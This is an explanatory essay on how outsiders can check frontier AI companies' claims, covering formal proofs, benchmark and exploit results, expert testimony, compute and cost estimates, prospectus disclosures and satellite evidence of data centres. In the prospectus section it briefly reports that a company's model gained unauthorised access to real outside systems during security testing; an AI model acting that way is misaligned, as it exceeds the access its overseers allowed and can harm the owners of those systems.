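# What Outsiders Can Know About AI at Large Technology Companies, and Why Company Claims Are Hard to Verify

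## The argument that outsiders must take company claims on trust

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of what the public hears about these systems comes from the companies themselves, in announcements, tables of scores and technical reports. Verifying a company's claim means showing that it is true with evidence that does not depend on the company's word. Writers disagree about how often outsiders can do this. Some think they hardly ever can, so the public must either trust the companies or suspend judgment. Others reply that the underlying techniques are common knowledge and that no company stays ahead, or gets away with a false claim, for long.

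### From training to release

To train an AI model, a company collects and filters an enormous body of text, computer code and images, and sets up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Thousands of specialised chips then repeatedly predict the next fragment of text, compare the prediction with the real fragment, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Most organisations could not afford the total arithmetic this takes, known as training compute. Outsiders can see some of the physical side, since data centres and chip purchases are hard to hide, but companies usually keep the mix of data, the size of the network and the settings of the run private.

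After its first stage of training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The company therefore trains it further on examples of good answers and on scored tasks, strengthening whatever tendencies led to high scores. Researchers have published the general methods, but most of the specific tasks and examples remain private.

Testing comes next, because nobody writes the model's abilities into it and staff have to find out what they have built. They run benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and sometimes give chosen outsiders privileged access, meaning more access than customers get. The company then reports the tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, but it chooses which tests to run and which to report.

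A company's staff may be using a model before the public can. Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spends months inside the company before release. Part of that time goes to safety testing. The company also has a reason to keep a model that helps its engineers and researchers, because selling it would give competitors the same help. Google, for instance, had a coding assistant, trained on proprietary data, that only its own engineers could use. If outsiders learn about this internal use at all, they learn about it from the company or its employees.

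Companies give outsiders different levels of access to their models. With a closed model, outsiders can send questions to the company's service and read the answers, but they can't access the weights. Anyone can download and study the weights of an open-weight model, though the training data and code may stay private. A company can also restrict a model to selected partners, or never release it.

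### Four kinds of claim

Company claims differ greatly in what it would take to check them. Some are about a result that a model produced or its level of performance. Others are about how a company made or uses a system, or about the abilities of a system that nobody outside the company has seen.

A mathematical proof is the clearest example of a result that outsiders can check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on Anthropic's staff, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. To check it, an outsider needs the files, enough computing power, and answers to four questions set out in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These are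 whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement rather than a subtly different one, and whether proof checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of release that all 175,187 modules compiled and that two independently written checkers accepted the full proof, one of them in under half an hour. He ran the tests with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, but the verdicts come from the checkers. The checks did not require access to the model used to find the proof, or trust in Anthropic.

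Claims about performance are harder to check. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos, a model it had given only to selected partners, could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time. *Against Credulous AI Hype* (2026), a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement, notes that the test used a copy of Firefox without some of its critical defences, and that nearly all the successes used two bugs that Firefox's developers had since fixed. When Anthropic took those two bugs out, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. Both figures come from Anthropic, and an outsider who wanted to check them would need the model, the test environment, the list of bugs, the number of attempts, and some assurance that descriptions of the bugs had not been in the training data.

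Delaney and Acharya repeat Google's claim about its own use of AI, that AI generates over 25% of its new code. To check this, an outsider would need a definition (does a line count if an engineer accepted a suggestion and then rewrote half of it?) and the company's internal logs, because Google's products don't show how their code was written. Outsiders also need internal records to check claims about how a model reached a result, even when the result itself is public. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem in computer science. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Anthropic said that an internal research version of Claude had found the proof, written the paper and translated the argument into Lean. A proof checker can confirm the theorem, but only the prompts,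 logs and failed attempts would show how many hints people gave along the way.

Outsiders have the least evidence for claims about unreleased models. In August 2025 OpenAI had a model with "gold medal-level performance" on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and did not plan to release it for months. Published solutions can show that the answers are right, but to confirm the model's ability, an outsider would need access to the model, or at least a supervised exam on new problems, with independent graders and a record of every attempt.

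### The premises

The case for scepticism runs as follows.

1. Rebuilding a frontier model costs too much for nearly everyone.
2. The makers publish too little for others to check their work.
3. Outsiders cannot test the strongest systems, and the tests they can run on other systems are unreliable.
4. The makers gain when people believe them.

Therefore outsiders have only the makers' word.

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport (2026), in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, wants readers to "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until someone has independently verified them.

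Cost matters because experimental scientists usually resolve doubts about a result by replicating it, which means producing it again independently. In 2025, Delaney and Acharya put the cost of a training run near $1 billion, more than a university laboratory can afford. Rival companies can afford it, however, and outsiders can check some claims without training another model. Someone who doubts that a model can do a task can test the model on that task. Replicating the training is necessary when the claim is about training itself, for example that a certain method caused a certain improvement.

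The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI companies, from one that deters hobbyists to one that would withstand the most capable attackers in the world. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 describes the model as "aligned with" the second level. Delaney and Acharya judge that nobody outside the companies can tell exactly which level any of them has reached, and they describe policymakers as "flying blind" about both the abilities and the protection of internal models.

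The premise about testing combines two complaints that call for different remedies. The first is that outsiders lack access. Newport could not tell how much better Mythos was than its predecessor because Anthropic had kept Mythos private. The second is that benchmarks may be unreliable. Newport notes that developers can tune a model to pass a benchmark, and *Against Credulous AI Hype* adds that hardly anyone has done the research needed to show that benchmarks measure the abilities they are supposed to. Better benchmarks would address the second complaint but not the first.

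The same post proposes reading every model release as advertising to customers and investors, given the billions at stake. One commenter doubted this because companies publish long documents that criticise their own products and admit errors outsiders would have struggled to discover, which seemed an odd way to sell software to businesses. Another answered that "too dangerous to release" had been a marketing line since GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Neither comment settles much. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show whether a claim is true. Critics have motives too. Aisle, the security company whose experiment many sceptics of Mythos cited, sells tools whose value depends on the model mattering less than the software around it.

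Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow for every claim. The first three rule out only the ways of checking a claim that involve the system itself, which are rebuilding it, reading how it works, and testing it. Checking the Riemann proof used none of these. The argument is strongest for unreleased models and for a company's account of its own internal use, where outsiders have mostly the company's word and whatever employees let slip. Released models fall between these cases, and the strength of the argument there depends a lot on how bad the outside tests are.

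The opposing view is that frontier models come from widely known methods applied with more data and more chips, not from secret techniques, so a competent outsider can judge whether a claim is plausible by checking whether it fits the trend. On this view, if a claim is true, someone else will soon match it. For example, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its own proof of VP ≠ VNP later on the same day that Anthropic released one. False claims should also be exposed soon. A commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype* argued that it would be a strange ploy for Anthropic to invent the unpublished software flaws it said Mythos had found, since people would discover the truth very quickly.

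This reply is good on how such systems work in general, which lets an outsider judge which claims would be surprising. It is weaker on what a particular system can do, since even the people who trained it had to test it to find out. A rival's success is partial evidence, because it shows that current methods can achieve the feat. It does not show that the first company's model performed as the company described, or with as little human help.

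### When it is reasonable to take someone's word

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why an outsider may be unable to understand a machine-learning system: the owner may keep it secret, the outsider may lack the expertise to read it, or the system may be too complex for human reasoning to follow even when fully disclosed. Disclosure removes only the first obstacle, and most citizens could make no sense of a model's weights if they were published. Company staff have the access and expertise that outsiders may lack, but they still face the complexity, so a company can sincerely make false claims about its model.

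The Riemann proof shows that a complex claim can still be verified. Golden (2026) reports in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press he did not yet understand the proof. But he thought the computer checked proofs far more strictly than he did, and that he would very probably be satisfied with any proof it accepted.

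People who consult a doctor ordinarily lack medical expertise, and philosophers have long asked when it is rational to rely on other people's knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses what reason a hearer has to accept a speaker's word, given that the speaker can lie or be mistaken. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a layperson without evidence for a proposition can rationally believe it if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons are evidence that the expert has made the necessary inquiry, not evidence for the proposition itself. Hardwig also held that a layperson who insists on thinking everything through alone will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

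Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. On this view, it is not irrational to believe a claim one could never check.

But Hardwig allowed exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thought such suspicions matter less among peers, because peers can test each other's arguments and will expose a biased one. The physicists came from many universities and laboratories, and one of them expected another group to have a better measurement within three years. When a company describes an unreleased model, nearly everyone who has both the competence and the evidence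 works for the company. The expert with an interest in the outcome, whom Hardwig treated as an exception, is therefore the norm here, and the peers who would expose a mistake cannot see the data. When peers can see the evidence, such an interest alone does not stop them from checking a claim. Alpöge announced his proof one day after his employer's stock market debut, and mathematicians could still check it.

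Goldman (2001), replying to Hardwig in *Experts*, thought laypeople did have something to go on. He listed five things they can examine: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree. On interests, he cited a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. An AI company reporting on its own model makes the product, funds the tests and runs them.

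Agreement has a trap in it, which Goldman made precise with probabilities. Suppose X believes a hypothesis H, and then Y turns out to believe it too. Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y repeats whatever X says, Y is equally likely to repeat X's claim whether it is true or false, so Y adds no evidence. Twenty news stories drawn from one press release are therefore no stronger evidence than the press release itself. Sceptics can also mistake one source for two. Newport cited both the head of the AI company Hugging Face and the security researcher Stanislav Fort as having found that small open-weight models could do much of what Mythos did. A reader replied beneath the post that the head of Hugging Face was only quoting Fort's experiment. The reader added that the experimenters had given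 the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs.

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, and explained how a novice could judge one. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but when the day comes, anyone can see whether the prediction was right. Outsiders can likewise check claims about an unreleased model later, if the company releases the model or publishes what it produced.

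The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reasons this way about rumours that AI companies have broken widely used encryption. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) takes them seriously partly because so many earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at the companies had proved correct. Separately, he says he has specific information about a coming breakthrough in the theory of code-breaking that endangers no system now in use, but that he cannot say more on the record. His readers are two steps from the evidence, because they have reasons to trust Aaronson, who in turn has reasons to trust what he has learned about the companies' work.

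## Financial records and physical traces: what frontier AI costs and who can pay

Outsiders can test the premise about cost better than the other three premises in the case for scepticism. Companies have to tell lenders, suppliers and shareholders what they spend, and some of that information reaches the public. Satellites can also photograph their data centres.

### The price of the frontier

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research organisation that collects data on the industry, shows the training compute of frontier language models growing about 5 times a year since 2020, or doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have grown more slowly, at about 3.5 times a year, largely because chips deliver more performance per dollar. That measure has risen by 49% a year since 2023, and dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year. If the trend held, a frontier run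 in 2026 cost around $3.5 billion, up from Delaney and Acharya's figure of $1 billion in 2025.

Companies train and run these models in data centres, the largest of which draw about a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. *Financing the AI Buildout*, by the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), puts the upfront cost at about $41 billion, with some two thirds spent on computing equipment and the rest on land, buildings and power.

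Few companies can spend on this scale. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, together spent about $97 billion on capital investments in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh gives a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash their businesses generate. These five companies own about two thirds of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, Google owned around a quarter and Meta roughly a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

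A company without such profits can still pay if others will lend to it. In November 2025 Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, yet it announced a $50 billion plan to build computing infrastructure. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, used later disclosures to trace nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders had arranged much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue surged. Borrowing leaves a paper trail, but Van Nieuwerburgh warns that leases, joint ventures and special-purpose companies can obscure who will owe what if a project fails.

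### Estimating a training run from outside

Someone who knows the hardware behind a training run can estimate its compute with one multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most arithmetic a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that chips achieve in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

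Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, makes a good historical case because Meta published the details. Meta trained it on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for some 75 days, or 6.5 million seconds, at about 40% utilisation. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that Meta used. So:

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 6.5 × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

A second method estimates the computation from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For every token (a fragment of text) in the training data, each weight takes part in about six operations, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. The model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, within a tenth of the first answer. Outsiders can count the weights because Meta released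 them, but they have to rely on Meta for the number of tokens, the number of chips and the length of the run. The agreement between the two methods shows that Meta's figures are consistent with each other, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

Multiplying chips by hours, and then by the hourly rental price of a chip, gives an estimate of the run's cost. Meta's 16,000 chips, running for 75 days, come to about 29 million chip-hours, which would cost $58 million at $2 an hour and $115 million at $4. Rental prices change a good deal, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that they had risen by about 30% since the start of the year.

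The cost of rebuilding a frontier model therefore depends heavily on when that model was at the frontier. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At the same utilisation, it could repeat the Llama run in about 19 hours.

Outsiders have to guess most of the inputs to their estimates for recent closed models, and the errors multiply. If the estimates of the number of chips and the training time are both 1.5 times the true figure, the result is more than twice the true figure. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has had only limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025, so its trend for training compute is less certain for the newest and most expensive systems.

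### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that competed with leading American ones, and put its training cost at $5.576 million. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many people mistook it for the full cost of developing such a model from scratch.

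An outsider can check whether this is plausible without training a model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The six-operations rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek reported about a tenth as many chip-hours as the Llama run, so the claim fits the model's design. Outsiders can confirm that design from the published weights, but they can't confirm the number of tokens that way.

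The figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said that it excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also leaves out salaries, data collection, and the training of another DeepSeek model, from the R1 series, whose outputs helped teach V3 to reason. The figure is also based on the price of renting the chips rather than buying them. The run used 2,048 chips for about 57 days. At $30,000 each, buying them would cost over $60 million, but the rental price covers only those 57 days of use.

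The omitted research can cost more than the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and other AI companies show the same pattern.

### What Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI have revealed

Before Anthropic published any accounts, outsiders pieced its finances together from other companies' records. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found in Amazon's quarterly report that Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic from 2023 to 2025 and could invest up to $5 billion more. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, an article in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, cited a source with direct knowledge of the bills. By that account, Anthropic paid Amazon's cloud business, only one of its suppliers,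 $1.35 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of Anthropic's internal projections that the company spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to training and $2.7 billion to serving customers.

SpaceX, a supplier to Anthropic that owns the Colossus data centres, had to describe its large contracts to investors before selling shares. According to the summary in inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, SpaceX disclosed in its May 2026 prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in total, and that either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice.

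In June 2026, Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, which keeps such drafts confidential. Reuters obtained a draft in September, and *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relayed its main figures. According to the draft, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times the 2024 figure and more than half of its operating expenses. Epoch AI's estimate had been only 7% too low, but it was not fully independent because it started from the company's own leaked projections.

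The public version, called an S-1 after the form companies file, followed on 26 October. In it Anthropic reported compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the second-quarter figure at $5.6 billion, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

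Press accounts of the same document don't always agree. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure in the first half, which is more than the $8.945 billion total that should include it. The lower total fits the other evidence better. Subtracting Forlini's second-quarter figure from it leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, and earlier press reports, which Epoch AI cited in May, had put the two quarters at around $3 billion and $6 billion. Anyone can settle such a conflict by checking the filing, which they couldn't do with a leaked draft.

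Anthropic added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending for that quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The amendment also provides a small test of how accurate financial leaks are. Press reports in mid-October, cited at the time in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), had put the quarter's revenue at $16.8 billion. The official figure was almost the same, and is rounded to $17 billion in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

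Anthropic's spending commitments are harder to establish. Reuters found at least $518 billion in the September draft, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or would owe regardless of usage. From the public S-1, Forlini reported $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud services and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* about another leak of the draft five days before the S-1's publication, had also reached $750 billion, but up to $150 billion of that was for deals still under negotiation. Amendments raised purchase and lease obligations to $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November.

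These totals cover different kinds of contract at different dates, so the rise from $518 billion to $900.9 billion does not mean that Anthropic's spending nearly doubled in six weeks. Much of the money is also due years from now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in, and that it plans around a scenario near the pessimistic end of its forecasts.

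The SpaceX contract appears in both companies' documents, so outsiders can compare them. SpaceX's prospectus included a $45 billion contract. Anthropic's draft included deals worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, and its public S-1 included up to $120.5 billion, from a series of agreements that began in May. The $45 billion contract was therefore an early part of a much larger arrangement.

For OpenAI, the public has had leaked figures and a few voluntary disclosures. Press reports put its cloud computing bill for 2025 at $16 billion. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the previous year's spending, which implies nearly $17 billion for 2025. OpenAI has also reported that the data centres it rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts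 the last two figures into the equivalent of about 0.4 million and 1.7 million H100s. An average of about one million chips running throughout 2025 comes to nearly 9 billion chip-hours, so a $16 billion bill works out at a little under $2 per chip-hour. That is close to the rental price DeepSeek assumed, which suggests that the leaked bill and the published capacity refer to the same chips.

### Why a prospectus is stronger evidence than a blog post

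Investors who sue over an exaggerated company blog post must usually prove that the company meant to deceive or was reckless. The law is much stricter about the registration statement, the document a company files to sell shares to the public, which consists mainly of the prospectus. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the statement was false about something important or left out a fact whose absence made it misleading. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, and deliberate falsehood is a crime. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, and auditors can be liable for the accounts they certify.

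When it filed, Anthropic still had an interest in looking valuable, but also a strong interest in getting the numbers right, as did the accountants, bankers and lawyers with access to its books. Unlike outside experts who doubt a claim about an unreleased model, auditors can see the evidence, and the law gives them a reason to report problems.

The SEC does not vouch for the contents of a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that it is a criminal offence to claim that one has.

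This liability applies to the version in effect when the company sells its shares. Anthropic could have corrected anything in the September draft before then, and most readers, including Dina, had not seen the draft and knew only what Reuters chose to report.

The standard of care also explains some gaps. When the October filing included results only through June, some people suspected Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that 26 days was too short to prepare results to the required standard, and predicted that the next amendment would include them, which it did five days later.

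Even accurate accounts need careful reading. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors could convert into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its operating loss was $693 million. Someone who saw only the net loss would badly misjudge whether Anthropic could pay for its computers.

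Liability encourages companies to mention every conceivable danger, because investors are more likely to sue over an omitted risk than an overstated one. Anthropic's risk section is about 94 pages long. A warning that something could happen is therefore weak evidence that it will. Statements about past events are stronger evidence. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

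Outsiders can learn much less from a prospectus about what the models can do. Accounting rules group spending by category, not by model, so a reader cannot work out what each model cost to train. The rules also don't require a company to publish training compute, test scores or the number of failed runs. Total spending is a poor guide to capability. At the end of 2025 Meta owned more AI compute than OpenAI rented, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up in frontier AI.

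### Satellite images, permits and power records

Data centres also leave physical evidence that does not depend on the owner's accounts. Satellite images show when construction starts, how large the buildings are and how much cooling equipment is on or beside them. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment gives a rough measure of the site's power. Permits for generators and turbines often state their capacity. An analyst can estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, then check the estimate against what is known about which chips the owner bought.

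Epoch AI's *AI data centers* applies this approach to 86 sites, which Epoch AI estimates held 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. The method also works where companies disclose little. Epoch AI used it to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Estimating the number of chips from power capacity depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, but many of OpenAI's chips are newer and do more work per watt. An outsider who assumed that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts powered only H100s would get about 1.4 million chips, a fifth fewer than Epoch AI's estimate.

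To estimate how much compute each developer uses, Epoch AI combines its analysis of large sites with financial filings, disclosures of power capacity and other analysts' figures. The estimates below are for December 2025, with ranges that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true number.

| Developer | Central estimate (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
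| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, within about 14% of the central estimate, because most of its chips were in two well-studied buildings in Memphis. For Google DeepMind, the true number could be anywhere from 36% below the central estimate to 61% above it. Analysts know fairly well how many chips Google owns, but not how it divides them between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and services such as recommendations. Satellite images can't show this division, because a building looks the same from above whether its chips are used to train a frontier model or select advertisements.

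The United States has no complete set of electricity records for data centres. Even the government-funded *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) took the input data for its estimate of national consumption from three commercial research firms. In November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration proposed replacing such estimates with an annual survey of data centres of one megawatt or more, and it is taking comments until late January 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of filers at 1,400. Figures for each site would make estimates of computing capacity more precise, but they would not show what the chips were computing.

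### Objections to the argument from cost

Epoch AI estimates that the top five frontier developers together accounted for less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI accounting for 10% to 15%. That leaves enough chips for others to train very large models, and developers can rent chips instead of buying them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

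Spare capacity of this kind helps only those who can pay for it, and it may shrink. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year while the world's supply triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Nobody knows whether either growth rate will last.

Another objection is that a company's total spending exaggerates what it would cost to copy its model. OpenAI's compute bill in 2025 was $16 billion, and about half of it went on serving users. If its research followed the pattern of 2024, less than half of the remainder, or under $4 billion, went on all the final training runs combined. Someone with the complete recipe could skip most of the experiments. A newcomer without it would have to repeat at least some of the research, and would probably pay for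 some failures too. The newcomer's cost would lie somewhere between the cost of the final run and the whole research budget, but outsiders can't tell where.

Testing a model costs far less than training one, and for verification this is the most important objection. A model needs about two operations per weight for each token when it answers a question, a third of what training takes, and tests involve far fewer tokens. If an outsider asked Llama 3.1 405B 10,000 questions and the model used 10,000 tokens on each, the test would need about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/470,000 of the compute Meta used for training. Even if the chips ran at only 4% of their peak speed, the test would take about 570 chip-hours and cost about $1,100 at $2 an hour, compared with $58 million for the training run.

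Harder tests cost more, particularly when a model spends hours writing and running software and testers repeat each task many times. But even a test a thousand times larger would cost about a fiftieth as much as training the model. So a university that could never build a frontier model can afford to examine one, if it can get access.

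## Published methods and open models: are the techniques widely understood?

Outsiders who can't get access to a model may still be able to reason about it if they know how companies build such models, and many researchers think outsiders largely do. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. In 2020 OpenAI researchers described how a model's errors shrink as training compute grows, and in 2022 they described how to turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it on human judgments of its answers. Competitors built on these papers.

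Proponents also point out that when one company demonstrates a new ability, others usually match it within months, without having seen the first company's code. They argue that matching an ability should take much longer if it depends on a large secret, and infer that the leaders' main advantage is the money they can spend.

### "No moat" and its successors

The best-known statement of this view is an internal Google memo, *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in May 2023 after it leaked. The weights of Meta's LLaMA had also leaked two months earlier, and hobbyists were adapting the model by training a small set of extra weights while leaving the original ones unchanged, which could cost as little as $100. The memo's author, a Google engineer, thought free models would soon be good enough for most people to stop paying for closed ones.

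The hobbyists' models were weaker than they looked. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests found that the training had brought almost no improvement except on tasks well covered by the copied answers. The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style. Customers also kept paying for closed models, as Anthropic's revenue shows.

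More recent proponents have better models to point to. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. In April 2026 Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking" and that open models were three to six months behind. He thought much of the progress now came from further training of existing models. In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. By contrast, they said nobody had used DeepSeek's famous R1 for economically valuable work.

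### How much of a model's score comes from compute?

If companies use much the same techniques, the compute behind a model should predict its performance fairly well. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, corrected for lucky guesses, and fitted this equation:

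log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds of a score y is ln(y / (1 − y)), which is zero at 50%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. The period effect captures progress shared by the whole field, and the developer effect captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute. The model effect captures the rest.

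Each effect on the score can be expressed as the increase in compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. The period effect for the last third of the data is 0.692, and the effect of a tenfold increase in compute is 0.789, so the period effect is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to reach a given score as one working at the end of the period. The range across developers was wider. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, while Microsoft and Nvidia used it about 60 times as efficiently. Among models from the same company, after allowing for compute and release date, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

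At the frontier, growth in compute mattered far more than these differences. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times as much compute, which on its own should have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 was for a Meta model, which subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90% at the frontier.

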